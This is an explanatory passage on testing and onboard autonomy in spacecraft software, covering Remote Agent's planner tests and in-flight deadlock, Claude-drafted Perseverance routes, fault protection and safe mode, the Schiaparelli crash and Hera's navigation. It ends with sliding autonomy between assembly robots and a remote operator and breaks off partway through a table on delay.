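The Remote Agent team tested hundreds of likely failures on the cheap machines and the most serious ones on the Papabed. It reserved the Hotbench and the DS1 Testbed for the expected flight scenarios and a few safety tests. In one kind of safety test, a script made Remote Agent use too much memory, processor time and communication capacity. Apart from sending a bad command, overusing these resources was the main way Remote Agent could harm the spacecraft. To guard against bad commands, engineers reviewed what Remote Agent had done in the expected scenarios, and software checked its commands against the flight rules.

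This division of work made sense because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on every platform, so an error in its reasoning should have appeared on a cheap simulator as well as on a realistic one. The argument is weaker for timing errors, because the platforms ran at different speeds and alongside different programs.

Nayak and colleagues report that tests on the cheap machines uncovered over 800 bugs in six months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports in two years, and Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months. The counts probably differ because developers fixed many bugs without reporting them formally. None of the totals shows how many bugs remained. More worrying, people filed 91 reports in the last four months before the flight, partly because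 Remote Agent had not run with the real flight software until November 1998.

Staff time limited the planner tests more than computer time did. Each round took nearly six work-weeks, including three to update the test cases and tools and one and a half to review the results. Running the tests took only a tenth of a week.

### 88 tests for two days of flight

In March 1999, the project cut the flight test from six days to two. This made the planner's problem harder because the shorter schedule had little spare time between activities. The planner had to backtrack more and sometimes ran out of time. It was too late to rebuild the whole set of tests.

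The team instead designed the new scenario to avoid the combinations that it knew were difficult. It then concentrated on one uncertainty, the moment at which a fault might force the planner to start again. Counting in seconds, there were

2 × 86,400 = 172,800 possible start times.

The testers used their knowledge of the planner's model to find the start times at which the plan's structure would change. For example, a plan that starts before a session of asteroid pictures must include it, while one that starts after the session does not. Between two such boundaries, plans should differ only in their timing, so a few tests can cover thousands of start times. The team found 25 boundaries and ran 88 tests at, near and between them, which revealed two more bugs.

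From the results, the team calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of start times. Over the two days, that comes to

0.005 × 172,800 s = 864 s ≈ 14 minutes.

The team also prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if a fault happened to fall in those 14 minutes.

The 0.5 per cent figure depends on the testers having found all the important boundaries. If they had picked 88 start times at random and seen no failures, the rule of three would have ruled out only failure rates above 3.4 per cent. The figure also covers only changes in the start time. In flight, the planner's list of asteroids did not match the one on the ground, but the planner still found a valid plan.

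The planner worked without a fault throughout the experiment, but Smith and colleagues write that "we still have no objective measure of the delivered reliability". Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but nobody had developed a comparable measure for a planner's model.

### Why a review board rejected fixes

From January 1999, a board of senior members of the Remote Agent project examined each proposed change, down to the individual lines of code, and voted on whether to allow it, even if it fixed a known bug. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests and became stricter as the flight approached. It turned down 10 of the first 46 requests and 8 of the last 20, including 6 of the last 10.

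Every fix changes software that has passed several rounds of testing, so engineers should in principle repeat those tests. The Hotbench could run only ten tests in four weeks, which left little room for repeats in the last months. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the flight scenario to avoid triggering it. This works if the team understands what triggers the bug, and it avoids the risk that a new fix has effects nobody has looked for.

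### How two threads came to wait for each other

No test had revealed the error that stopped Remote Agent on 18 May, when it failed to shut down the engine. The executive consisted of several threads, sequences of steps that take turns on the same processor. Two of them, called A and B here, alternated. Each waited for the other's signal, did its work and signalled back.

A signal could wake a thread only if the thread was already asleep. To avoid missing signals that arrived while it was busy, thread A compared a counter of B's signals with the last value it had noted, and went to sleep only if the counter had not changed. It could still miss a signal that arrived in the short gap between checking the counter and going to sleep.

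| Step | Usual order | Order in flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks the counter and finds no new signal | A checks the counter and finds no new signal |
| 2 | A goes to sleep | B sends its signal, which has no effect because A is still awake |
| 3 | B sends its signal and wakes A | B waits for a signal from A |
| 4 | A does its work and signals B | A goes to sleep and waits for a signal from B |
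| 5 | Both continue | Both wait forever |

Programmers call this a deadlock. They can prevent it by putting the check and the sleep into a critical section, a piece of code that other threads cannot interrupt. B's signal would then arrive either before the check, so A would notice it, or after A was asleep, so it would wake A.

The two threads had passed through this gap thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock, in more than 300 hours of system tests. The testers did not control the order in which the threads ran, which depended on small differences in timing. If the chance of a deadlock was 1 in 10,000 each time, then 5,000 passes would miss it with a probability of

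(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%.

Repeating the tests would also help little if timing on the ground differed from timing in flight. Havelund and colleagues explain that the order in which threads run is very sensitive to the operating system and to other running tasks. The deadlock occurred within a day of Remote Agent taking control, so it may well have been more likely in flight than on the ground.

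### A new scenario without the patch

After finding the missing critical section, the team wrote a patch and tested it overnight on the Papabed, along with the new six-hour scenario. The project flew the scenario but rejected the patch.

The scenario changed only what Remote Agent had to do, and the team could run all six hours of it before the flight. The patch changed the executive, so it could affect anything the executive did. One night of testing also could not show that the patch prevented the deadlock, because the unpatched software had already run thousands of times without one.

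The project judged from the ground tests that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. One deadlock in roughly 320 hours of ground and flight time suggests a chance of about

6 ÷ 320 ≈ 2%.

The flight alone gives a less comfortable estimate. The first run had lasted about 20 hours before the team noticed the problem. At one deadlock per 20 hours, the chance of another within six hours is

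1 − e^(−6/20) ≈ 26%.

Neither estimate is reliable, since both rest on a single event. Refusing the patch was still sensible, because another deadlock would have done little harm, while nobody knew how much harm an undiscovered error in the patch might do. The first deadlock had left the spacecraft healthy, and the team had tested a procedure that would achieve most of the remaining objectives even if it happened again.

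### Searching every order of events

Two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error elsewhere in the executive. They used the model checker SPIN, a program that explores every order in which the steps of parallel tasks can occur. Even two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and ordinary tests try only the orders that happen to come up.

In April and May 1997, the researchers analysed the part of the executive that prevented tasks from interfering with each other. Before taking pictures, for example, a task would lock the condition "camera on" so that no other task could switch the camera off. A monitoring program slept until something changed, then checked whether all the locked conditions still held. SPIN tested two rules:

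- Every task releases its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it stops.

The search found five errors, four of them caused by unexpected timing. In one, a condition failed after the monitoring program had checked for changes but before it went to sleep, so the program missed the change, just as thread A later missed B's signal. The researchers recommended a critical section. Remote Agent's programmers acknowledged that ordinary testing would probably not have found these errors.

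SPIN could not analyse the original program directly, so the researchers first spent 12 work-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks and conditions. The analysis took about a week, and each search ran for at most 20 seconds. They had no proof that the simplified model preserved every error in the original, so finding no errors would not have guaranteed that the software was correct. But all the errors they found were also in the real code.

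Programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended, so the analysis did not prevent the deadlock. The researchers also had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive, since they were trying out the method. But by 1997 the project team knew what this kind of mistake looked like, and even without a model checker they could have searched later code for other places where a thread checked for a signal and then went to sleep.

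After the deadlock, the same research group tried to find it without help from Remote Agent's team. They received the source code on a Friday and were told that the failure involved communication between a planning process and an executive process. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another built a simplified version in Java, which a tool called Java PathFinder translated for SPIN. SPIN had found the deadlock by Sunday morning.

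The weekend experiment shows that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether the group would have found the error before the flight, because they knew that one existed and roughly where to look. Several of them also recognised the pattern from 1997.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had focused too much of their testing on the models of the spacecraft and too little on the general programs that used them. They recommended formal analysis of those programs, which would be expensive, but later missions could share the cost. This analysis would not show whether a planner's model describes the spacecraft correctly.

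### Routes drafted by an AI model

JPL's engineers used Anthropic's AI model Claude to draft the waypoints for Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. They needed to know only whether these two routes were safe, whereas Remote Agent's testers had tried to establish how their planner would plan in every situation. The neural network that Abcouwer and colleagues tested for AutoNav has a similar role to Claude's, because a separate check must still approve each path.

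JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the inputs as high-resolution images from the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and terrain slope data. The model identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving rovers. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the language rover planners use.

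People then reviewed the routes and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. At one point the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, and AutoNav cannot recognise sand as a hazard. Claude had seen only overhead images, but the planners also had ground-level images that showed the ripples more clearly, and they divided that part of the route more precisely.

JPL states that the AI used the same images and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with the missing ground-level pictures. NASA also describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but that can be true only of Claude's draft, and even the draft drew on the planners' past work. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, more accurately describes the drives as planned with the help of AI-generated waypoints.

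Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says the check was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the way. With that many variables, engineers could examine each drive closely, but this doesn't mean they tested the route under 500,000 different conditions. A simulation can also miss a hazard that is absent from its terrain map, however many variables it tracks.

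Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. It still used AutoNav to choose its own path between waypoints. NASA's map of the second drive marks seven waypoints and shows the rover's actual track closely following the planned one. That drive took two and a half hours, or about 98 metres an hour, which is the rover's usual speed when it drives itself.

A rover that waits for permission may lose a sol, whereas a planner on Earth can approve or correct a draft plan within the same shift. Reviewing drafts on Earth can't help with decisions that depend on what the rover finds after the uplink, so it complements AutoNav but can't replace it.

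The method does not seem to have become routine in the following months. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes. The same month, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) still described the AI-planned drives as a 2025 test.

### What two successful drives can show

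The two drives show that an AI model can draft a route that passes JPL's checks after small corrections, and that a rover can then follow it. They say very little about how often such drafts would fail. Even if 78 per cent of comparable drives failed, two in a row would succeed with a probability of

0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 5%,

so by the usual 95 per cent standard, two successes only rule out failure rates above about 78 per cent. Nobody would expect a rate anywhere near that high, but the reason lies in the checks and in AutoNav's long record, not in these two drives.

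Success on Mars is also a poor measure of Claude's planning, because people corrected the route and AutoNav steered around obstacles. A mediocre set of waypoints could have led to the same result. JPL could test the drafts more directly without using rover time. It could give Claude the data from past drives and ask experienced planners to compare its routes with the ones people drew, without telling them which was which. The planners could also count the corrections each route needed and separately record those that prevented real danger.

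JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. Neither JPL nor Anthropic has given measured times to support this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. A fair measurement would include the time spent preparing the data and reviewing Claude's draft, as well as the time Claude takes to write it.

Halving the time spent planning the route would also shorten the whole shift by much less than half. If planners spent one hour of a five-hour shift drawing the route, Claude would save 30 minutes, or 10 per cent of the shift. Anthropic expects the saved time to allow more drives, but Perseverance can usually receive commands only once a sol, so finishing half an hour earlier does not by itself add another drive. The extra half hour could help when data arrive late and planners would otherwise run out of time, or it could let them prepare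 a longer route in the same shift.

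## Handling faults, landings and encounters without Earth

Engineers cannot test a spacecraft against every possible fault, so they also program it to respond to faults that people on Earth will learn about too late. In ordinary flight, the spacecraft usually stops work and waits for instructions, but stopping during a landing, an entry into orbit or a fast flyby can lose the mission. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a design guideline based on missions such as Voyager and Cassini, therefore recommends that the onboard software put the spacecraft into a safe state during most of a mission, but prioritize finishing a critical event, such as entering orbit, over protecting the spacecraft. The spacecraft should be able to remain in the safe state for about two weeks without help.

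### From an odd reading to safe mode

Under the guideline, onboard software handles a fault only if ground controllers can't, or if the spacecraft needs a response within two weeks. Controllers handle the rest, and they also diagnose every fault and decide how the spacecraft returns to normal operations.

*Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes a hypothetical fault that nobody on Earth could have handled. If a valve on Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, had failed to close after the spacecraft repressurized its fuel tanks, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first high reading arrived on Earth, more than an hour later.

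Fault protection starts with a monitor, a small program that compares a measurement with a threshold. A single high reading is weak evidence because electrical noise can produce one. Some monitors therefore count consecutive high readings and act only when the count reaches a set number, which engineers call a persistence filter. Suppose a monitor reads a sensor once a second and one reading in 1,000 is falsely high (the figures are invented). Without a filter, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day. If it waits for three high readings in a row, the rate falls to roughly

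86,400 × (1/1,000)³ ≈ 0.00009 a day,

or one false alarm in 32 years, and the response starts only two seconds later.

That calculation holds only if the errors are independent. A broken sensor may be wrong every time, so a longer count won't help. JPL's guideline therefore calls for two independent detections where a sensor error could otherwise trigger a severe response, such as an irreversible switch to backup hardware.

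Once a monitor has confirmed a fault, the software tries the mildest remedy first. For a valve like Cassini's, the steps might look like this (again with invented details):

| Time after first high reading | Action | Effect on planned work |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | Count three high readings | None |
| 3 seconds | Command the valve to close again | None if it closes |
| 10 seconds | Close a second valve in the same line | Later engine firings may have to wait |
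| 20 seconds | Shut down the propulsion system and enter safe mode | Everything stops until Earth responds |

Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that a subsystem may repair itself if doing so doesn't disturb any other. Software on the main computer handles wider problems. To keep the spacecraft's behaviour predictable, designers assume that faults come one at a time, and the software treats further alarms during a response as symptoms of the first fault. This software follows prepared rules, whereas Remote Agent's Livingstone searched a model of the spacecraft for the most likely cause.

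### Safe mode and the search for contact

Safe mode is the general response to faults that the software cannot repair locally. It stops the current command sequence, switches off nonessential equipment and turns the spacecraft to an orientation that keeps its temperature stable. It also usually switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries little data but does not need precise pointing. NASA's software engineering handbook adds that the spacecraft must generate at least as much power as it uses and stay healthy without immediate commands.

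When protecting the hardware, receiving commands and transmitting conflict, JPL's guideline prioritizes them in that order. Receiving ranks above transmitting because the ground can still send repair commands to a spacecraft that cannot transmit, but not to one that cannot receive. After safe mode cancels an ordinary sequence, the software is not allowed to restart it by itself, so control of the planned work returns to the ground.

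Engineers have to prepare separately for when no commands arrive. A command-loss timer counts the time since the spacecraft last received a command. If that time reaches a set limit, the software starts trying other ways to receive. Morgan lists possible causes that include a failed receiver, a spacecraft pointing the wrong way, and an uplinked sequence that switched off a radio by mistake. The fault may also be in an antenna on Earth. The software cannot tell which of these has happened, so each step of its search has to be harmless to a healthy spacecraft.

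Suppose a spacecraft has two receivers and two antennas and tries each combination for 12 hours. One full search then takes

2 × 2 × 12 hours = 48 hours.

Each trial has to last long enough for controllers to get time on a ground antenna and for their signal to arrive. Most fault responses stop after their last step, so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. The command-loss response instead repeats until a command gets through.

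The timer must also allow for normal gaps between contacts. According to ESA's *Cruise control* (2026), controllers typically contacted the asteroid probe Hera twice a week during its cruise. A two-day timer would have started a needless search every week, but a timer of several months would leave the spacecraft idle for that long after a real failure.

### Ten days before Pluto

Controllers lost the signal from NASA's New Horizons at about 2 p.m. Eastern time on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only pass by Pluto. They had it back within 90 minutes, according to briefing notes in The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*. A command and its reply took nine hours, so controllers could not have restored the signal in that time. The onboard software had switched to the backup computer, entered safe mode and begun transmitting again.

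The main computer had been compressing science data while it received the commands for the flyby. "The two were more than the processor could handle at one time," project manager Glen Fountain said in PBS's *New Horizons hits speed bump, resumes stride* (2015). NASA found no hardware or software fault on the spacecraft and traced the problem to a timing flaw in the command sequence, so the error was human. JPL's guideline does not require fault protection to guard against operator errors, but a general response such as safe mode can still contain them.

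New Horizons left safe mode on 5 July. SpaceNews reported that Alan Stern, who led the science team, postponed observations until 7 July, when the flyby sequence was due to begin. The mission therefore lost about three days of distant observations. Stern said in IFLScience's *New Horizons suffers anomaly* (2015) that the loss "won't change an A-plus even into an A".

The same response on 14 July would have been far more costly. New Horizons passed Pluto at about 14 kilometres a second, so during one exchange with Earth it travelled

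9 × 3,600 s × 14 km/s ≈ 450,000 km,

farther than the Moon is from Earth. Its closest approach was about 12,500 kilometres. By the time controllers could have restarted the observations, the best of them would have been impossible.

The risk was not negligible. Discover's *New Horizons Spacecraft Temporarily Loses Communication With Earth* counts nine safe modes in more than 3,000 days of flight. If they came at random, the chance of at least one during the nine days of the flyby sequence was about

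1 − e^(−9 × 9/3,000) ≈ 2.7%.

The true risk was probably higher, because the computer had more to do than during the quiet years of cruise.

### Changing the rules for a critical event

The New Horizons team changed the fault rules for the flyby. In encounter mode, the software would repair what it could and rejoin the timetable instead of entering safe mode and waiting for instructions from Earth. The spacecraft completed the flyby without entering safe mode again.

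JPL's guideline asks for two ways to switch a fault response on or off where possible, one through the stored sequence and one through the ground or other fault software. As a rule, responses should stay on for the whole mission, because someone who turns one off may forget to turn it back on. Engineers may still disable some responses for a critical event so that a false alarm cannot interrupt it. In ordinary flight, a false alarm must not endanger the spacecraft or the mission, but for the responses left on during a critical event, this is only a goal.

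Morgan explains that a critical sequence, unlike other sequences, may pause for a repair and then continue by itself. For example, Cassini's sequence for entering orbit around Saturn could switch engines and start again.

Carrying on despite a fault is reasonable when stopping would certainly lose the event and the fault might not. But a mission like New Horizons had to send its pictures home over many months after the flyby. A fault that could destroy the spacecraft still warranted a response, because the stored data would have been lost too.

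### What each spacecraft could decide on approach

Three NASA missions gave their software different amounts of freedom in the last minutes before contact.

| | OSIRIS-REx, 2020 | Perseverance, 2021 | DART, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Sampling the asteroid Bennu | Landing on Mars | Crashing into the asteroid Dimorphos |
| One-way signal time | 18.5 minutes | 11.4 minutes | 38 seconds |
| Prepared on Earth | Hazard map and catalogue of surface features | Hazard map of the landing area | Rules for finding and tracking the target |
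| Decided on board | Whether to touch the surface | Where to land | How to correct the course |
| Way to abandon the attempt | Back away before contact | None | None needed |

OSIRIS-REx had to touch down inside a site about 16 metres across, surrounded by boulders. During the descent on 20 October 2020, its software compared camera images with the stored catalogue to work out where it was heading. If the software predicted contact with an area that the team had marked as hazardous, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters at a height of about five metres and back away. At its approach speed of 10 centimetres a second, it would be about 50 seconds from contact at that height, and an exchange with Earth took 37 minutes. The spacecraft had enough nitrogen gas for three sampling attempts, so a false alarm would have delayed sampling without ending the mission. The software did not trigger a retreat,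 and the spacecraft touched Bennu within a metre of its target.

Perseverance could not abort its landing on Mars on 18 February 2021. While the rover hung from its parachute, its software matched camera images to a map made from orbital pictures. It then chose the safest spot within reach, using a second map that marked the ground people had judged hazardous. The software could not avoid a rock that was missing from this map. The descent took about seven minutes, and the rover had been on the ground for more than four minutes by the time the first signal of its entry into the atmosphere reached Earth.

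DART had to hit Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide, at about 6 kilometres a second. Its guidance software took over the steering roughly four hours before impact on 26 September 2022. For most of that time, the camera could not resolve Dimorphos separately from Didymos, the larger asteroid it orbits, so the software steered by Didymos first and switched to Dimorphos in the last hour.

Because of the signal delay, a command sent less than 38 seconds before impact would have reached DART too late. Controllers needed at least 76 seconds to react to something in a picture, since the picture had to reach Earth and a command had to travel back. DART covered about 460 kilometres in that time. The practical limit came earlier, because people also need time to understand a problem and prepare a command. DART stopped making its own corrections about two and a half minutes before impact, then coasted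 into its target.

### How Schiaparelli calculated a negative height

ESA's Schiaparelli module crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software calculated that it was below the ground. It had no second attempt and no way back up, like Perseverance, but its software had a wrong picture of its own orientation. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, the public version of the inquiry report, reconstructs the descent:

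| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute |
| Just after inflation | The module swings, and its rotation sensor reaches its maximum reading |
| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield drops away as planned |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and measures distances correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | It releases the parachute and back shell |
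| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The module hits the surface at about 150 metres a second |

The software tracked the module's orientation by multiplying its rate of rotation by time and adding up the results. The rotation sensor could measure only up to a certain rate. Above that, it set a saturation flag, and while the flag was set, the software calculated orientation as if the module were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate.

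In fact, the module was swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second, so its real movements largely cancelled out. The assumed ones kept adding up. ESA's first statement, which The Planetary Society's *Schiaparelli investigation update; crash site in color from HiRISE* quotes, put the length of the saturation at about one second. The inquiry found a final error of about 165 degrees, which suggests an assumed rate of around 165 degrees a second. The engineers had believed that the flag would stay up for only 15 milliseconds. At the same rate, the error would then have been

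165° × 0.015 ≈ 2.5°,

and the inquiry concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded.

For more than half a minute, the error did no visible harm. The module hung almost straight down under its parachute, and the heat shield dropped off on a timer. The trouble began when the software combined the wrong orientation with correct radar distances. In simplified form, it calculated

height = radar distance × cos(tilt).

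With a true tilt close to zero, a radar distance of 3.7 kilometres means a height of 3.7 kilometres. With an estimated tilt of 165 degrees, it becomes

3.7 km × cos(165°) ≈ −3.6 km.

The software then applied its landing rules to this height estimate of −3.6 kilometres. It released the parachute because the estimate was below the set limit. It was programmed to stop the thrusters once the module's energy, calculated from its height and speed, had fallen far enough. The large negative height met that condition at once, so the thrusters fired for three seconds instead of the planned 30. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the module also switched on the systems meant for use on the ground.

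### The check that blamed the wrong instrument

When the radar came on, Schiaparelli's software compared the changes in height and speed from the radar with those from the motion sensors, and detected a mismatch that lasted more than five seconds. The designers had considered only one explanation for a mismatch, a faulty radar, so the procedure did not check the module's estimated orientation. Since the module could not land without radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after a time limit.

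The radar echoes showed that the estimated orientation was impossible, because a module that was nearly upside down would have pointed its radar at the sky and received no echo from the ground. Tolker-Nielsen also lists simpler checks that the software should have made. Height cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second, and the module's downward acceleration during the final descent should never exceed gravity.

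Schiaparelli needed a true height to land, so rejecting the false one would not have been enough to save it. The inquiry board believed that the onboard equipment could have supplied a true height, since the radar's several beams can also show how far a lander is tilted. With this backup, the module might have landed despite the sensor error. OSIRIS-REx could leave if a prediction was bad, but a lander under a parachute cannot turn back, so it needs another way to continue.

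The team had missed the problem at several points in its preparations. The simulations used a parachute model that understated the motion, while NASA's more detailed model produced many cases in which the sensor saturated. The main test bench could not feed simulated motion into the real sensor. After the sensor was delivered, nobody tested how it behaved at saturation. ESA's own simulations had produced a rotation rate above 150 degrees a second, but the team allowed too little margin and did not treat saturation as a danger.

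More testing of the flight software against its specification would not have helped much, because the software did what the specification required. The board also remarks that if the saturation flag had been shorter, the other weaknesses would probably not have been found. The landing would then have succeeded, but the design would still have accepted an impossible height as valid.

### Hera among the boulders at Didymos

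Hera, which ESA launched in October 2024 to study the asteroid that DART struck, is the newest test of setting in advance what a spacecraft may do on its own. It left Earth without its full set of fault responses because missing the launch date would have meant a two-year wait for Mars to be in position for a flyby. Controllers watched the spacecraft closely until engineers completed the missing software.

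The team then spent more than a year and a half checking Hera's autonomous functions, with 50 days of ground tests. In July 2026 they uploaded the software for the asteroid phase. The software can keep the camera pointed at either asteroid as the spacecraft's path changes, and fly Hera away if it detects a risk of collision.

Hera has arrived and begun its first survey from 25 to 30 kilometres away. Its path gives it some protection if the software fails. ESA's *Hera operations* describes a series of slow flybys, each ending with a thruster firing that turns the spacecraft back. If a firing fails, Hera drifts away from the asteroids.

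Hera's typical speed relative to the asteroids is about 12 centimetres a second, according to ESA's *Virtual flying lessons for Hera asteroid mission*. At that speed, it would take

25,000 m ÷ 0.12 m/s ≈ 58 hours

to cover 25 kilometres, but only 4.6 hours to cover 2 kilometres. A signal currently needs about 21.5 minutes for the round trip, which is short by comparison. Preparing commands takes longer. ESA's *Finding Hera’s way* (2026) says that the navigation team may need 10 hours to produce one set. People on Earth can therefore manage the distant flybys, but not corrections during a pass within 2 kilometres.

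The navigation method also has to change close to the asteroid. From farther out, the software can steer by the centre of an asteroid's outline, a method the team tested using Earth and the Moon as targets soon after launch. Within 2 kilometres of Dimorphos, the surface fills the picture, so the software follows boulders and craters from one image to the next, as ESA's *Hera asteroid mission tested self driving technique at Mars* explains. The team tried this on Mars during the flyby in March 2025.

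ESA originally planned to use the fully autonomous mode only towards the end of the mission. On 30 November 2026, GMV, the company that led the development of the guidance system, announced that Hera had been using autonomous navigation since the start of operations at the asteroids because earlier tests had gone well. The early start shows that ESA trusts the system, but the announcement does not include figures for its accuracy or how often it has corrected the spacecraft's path. GMV also says that Hera can carry out its planned operations without needing to communicate with ground control. ESA's navigators still calculate the orbits of Hera and both asteroids and prepare the spacecraft's commands, and several teams check the results independently.

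A collision check is unreliable if the spacecraft's position estimate is wrong, as it was on Schiaparelli. In a master's thesis on Hera's very close flybys, Califano (2023) explored three ways to judge, without relying on the main navigation software, whether the path is safe. Two of them estimate how close the spacecraft will come to each asteroid and compare that distance with a keep-out sphere around it.

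Hera's next approach, planned for December 2026, will bring it to about 13 kilometres from the two asteroids. GeekRadar's *Hera finds a crater as wide as one face of Dimorphos* (2026) reports that the spacecraft's long-exposure pictures have revealed hundreds of small boulders moving around them. A single exposure does not show whether a boulder will cross Hera's path, so the flight team has to track the boulders through successive pictures. At its usual speed, Hera would take 30 hours to cover 13 kilometres, so ground controllers would still have time to change the plan.

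## Dividing assembly work between robots and a remote operator

Hera's controllers command a single spacecraft. Building a solar power array in orbit or a habitat on Mars would take several robots, and a person might have to solve one robot's problem while the others keep working. Under sliding autonomy, control of parts of a task can pass between robot and human during the work. Some engineers call this "adjustable autonomy", but Sellner, Heger and colleagues, in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006), prefer "sliding" because "adjustable" suggests a level set before work begins.

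Their group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh studied the idea in Trestle, a NASA-funded project that has since ended. They hoped that a few operators on Earth could one day oversee many robot teams building kilometre-wide structures in orbit. All their experiments took place on the ground.

### Three robots and a square frame

The robots had to join four beams and four corner pieces, called nodes, into a square. The nodes stood on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, so a node would roll away when a beam pushed it unless something held it still.

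| Robot | Equipment | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Roving Eye | Wheeled base with two cameras that can turn and tilt | Measures where the beams, nodes and other robots are |
| Crane | Overhead platform that can move and tilt in any direction | Lowers a hollow frame onto a node to brace it |
| Mobile Manipulator | Wheeled base with a jointed arm and an electromagnet | Carries each beam and inserts its ends into the nodes |

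For each side of the square, the Crane braced a node while the Mobile Manipulator inserted one end of a beam. The Crane and the Roving Eye then moved to the other end, and the robots repeated the operation. Only the Roving Eye could see the workspace, so the other two depended on its measurements. The team had simplified the Roving Eye's job by sticking bar codes on all the important objects.

The control software, Syndicate, gave each robot a layer that reacted quickly to sensor readings and an executive layer that managed its tasks. Each layer could exchange data with the same layer on another robot. During an insertion, for example, the Roving Eye sent positions straight to the Mobile Manipulator's fast layer, and the executives kept the Roving Eye from driving away until the beam was in place. The design also included a planner, but the team had not built it, so the tasks followed a fixed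 order. Simmons, Singh and colleagues explain in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly* that the robots could retry a failed step but could not look for another way to reach the goal.

### Acting and monitoring

Syndicate divided nearly every task into an action and a monitor. The action moved the robot, and the monitor detected failures and determined when the task was finished. A human could take over either part.

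The Mobile Manipulator was good at inserting beams, but the final gap between beam and node was about as small as the error in the camera measurements. The software therefore sometimes couldn't distinguish a fully inserted beam from a jammed one. A person watching the video could pick up other clues, so it made sense for the robot to insert the beams and the human to monitor it.

The opposite division worked better when the Roving Eye lost sight of a bar code. Its software searched in a fixed grid pattern, whereas a person who understood the room's layout knew where to look. But a person couldn't easily tell when the software had recognised a code, so the human turned the cameras while the software detected the code and kept control of the robot's wheels.

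The monitors also kept the team coordinated. If the operator used the Crane to brace a node, the Roving Eye continued to track it. Once the node was secure, the Mobile Manipulator approached with the beam without further command. This worked only while the operator roughly followed the robots' plan. If the operator did extra tasks or undid earlier work, the robots lost coordination.

### Who may start a handover

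With system-initiative control, the robots can request help but the human can't interrupt them. This suits an operator who has other work or several teams to supervise. With mixed-initiative control, the robots can still request help, but the human can also take over at any time. This lets an operator prevent a mistake that the software hasn't detected, but only by watching the robots continuously.

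The project could also assign certain tasks to the operator in advance, as CMU Robotics Institute's *TRESTLE* describes. That is simpler, but the division stays the same even when the robot is doing well or the operator is doing badly.

### Who should try next

A simple rule would be to let the robot try twice and then call a human. Sellner and colleagues instead had the software compare how long the task should take if the robot made the next attempt with how long it should take if the human did. For the robot, the expected time is

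p × S + (1 − p) × (F + N),

where p is the robot's chance of success, S is the time a successful attempt takes, F is the time a failed one takes, and N is the expected time to finish the task after that failure. To find N, the software makes the same comparison again, now with one failure on the robot's record. It calculates the human's expected time in the same way and chooses whichever is shorter.

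Suppose a robot succeeds with a probability of 0.75 in 440 seconds, a failed attempt costs 600 seconds, and the human then always succeeds in 820 seconds (the example is invented, though most of the values are close to the team's measurements). If the robot tries first, the expected time is

0.75 × 440 + 0.25 × (600 + 820) = 685 s.

The human would need 820 seconds from the start, so the robot should try first. If its chance of success is only 0.4, the expected time rises to

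0.4 × 440 + 0.6 × (600 + 820) = 1,028 s,

and the human should take the task. The two choices are equal when the robot's chance is about 61 per cent.

In the example, the task goes to the human after one failure. Under the full rule, that would happen only if the robot's chance of success had by then fallen below 61 per cent. Such a drop is plausible because one failure was a good predictor of another in the laboratory. The software therefore kept separate records for first attempts, attempts after one failure, and so on.

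The software also kept a record for each operator. Because beginners improve quickly, it fitted a logarithmic learning curve to a beginner's times to forecast the next one. After 15 to 20 attempts at a task, it treated the operator as an expert and used their average time as the forecast. An attempt that took much longer than usual counted as a failure. The software relied mainly on this rule to request control back, because operators rarely gave it up voluntarily.

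### How delay moves the choice

If the operator moves and waits, as Ferrell's volunteers did, a task of 100 movements takes 100 seconds longer for every second of delay. The table applies this to the robot with a 0.4 chance of success.

| Operator's location | Delay both ways | Human first | Robot first, then human | Who tries first | Robot tries first if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
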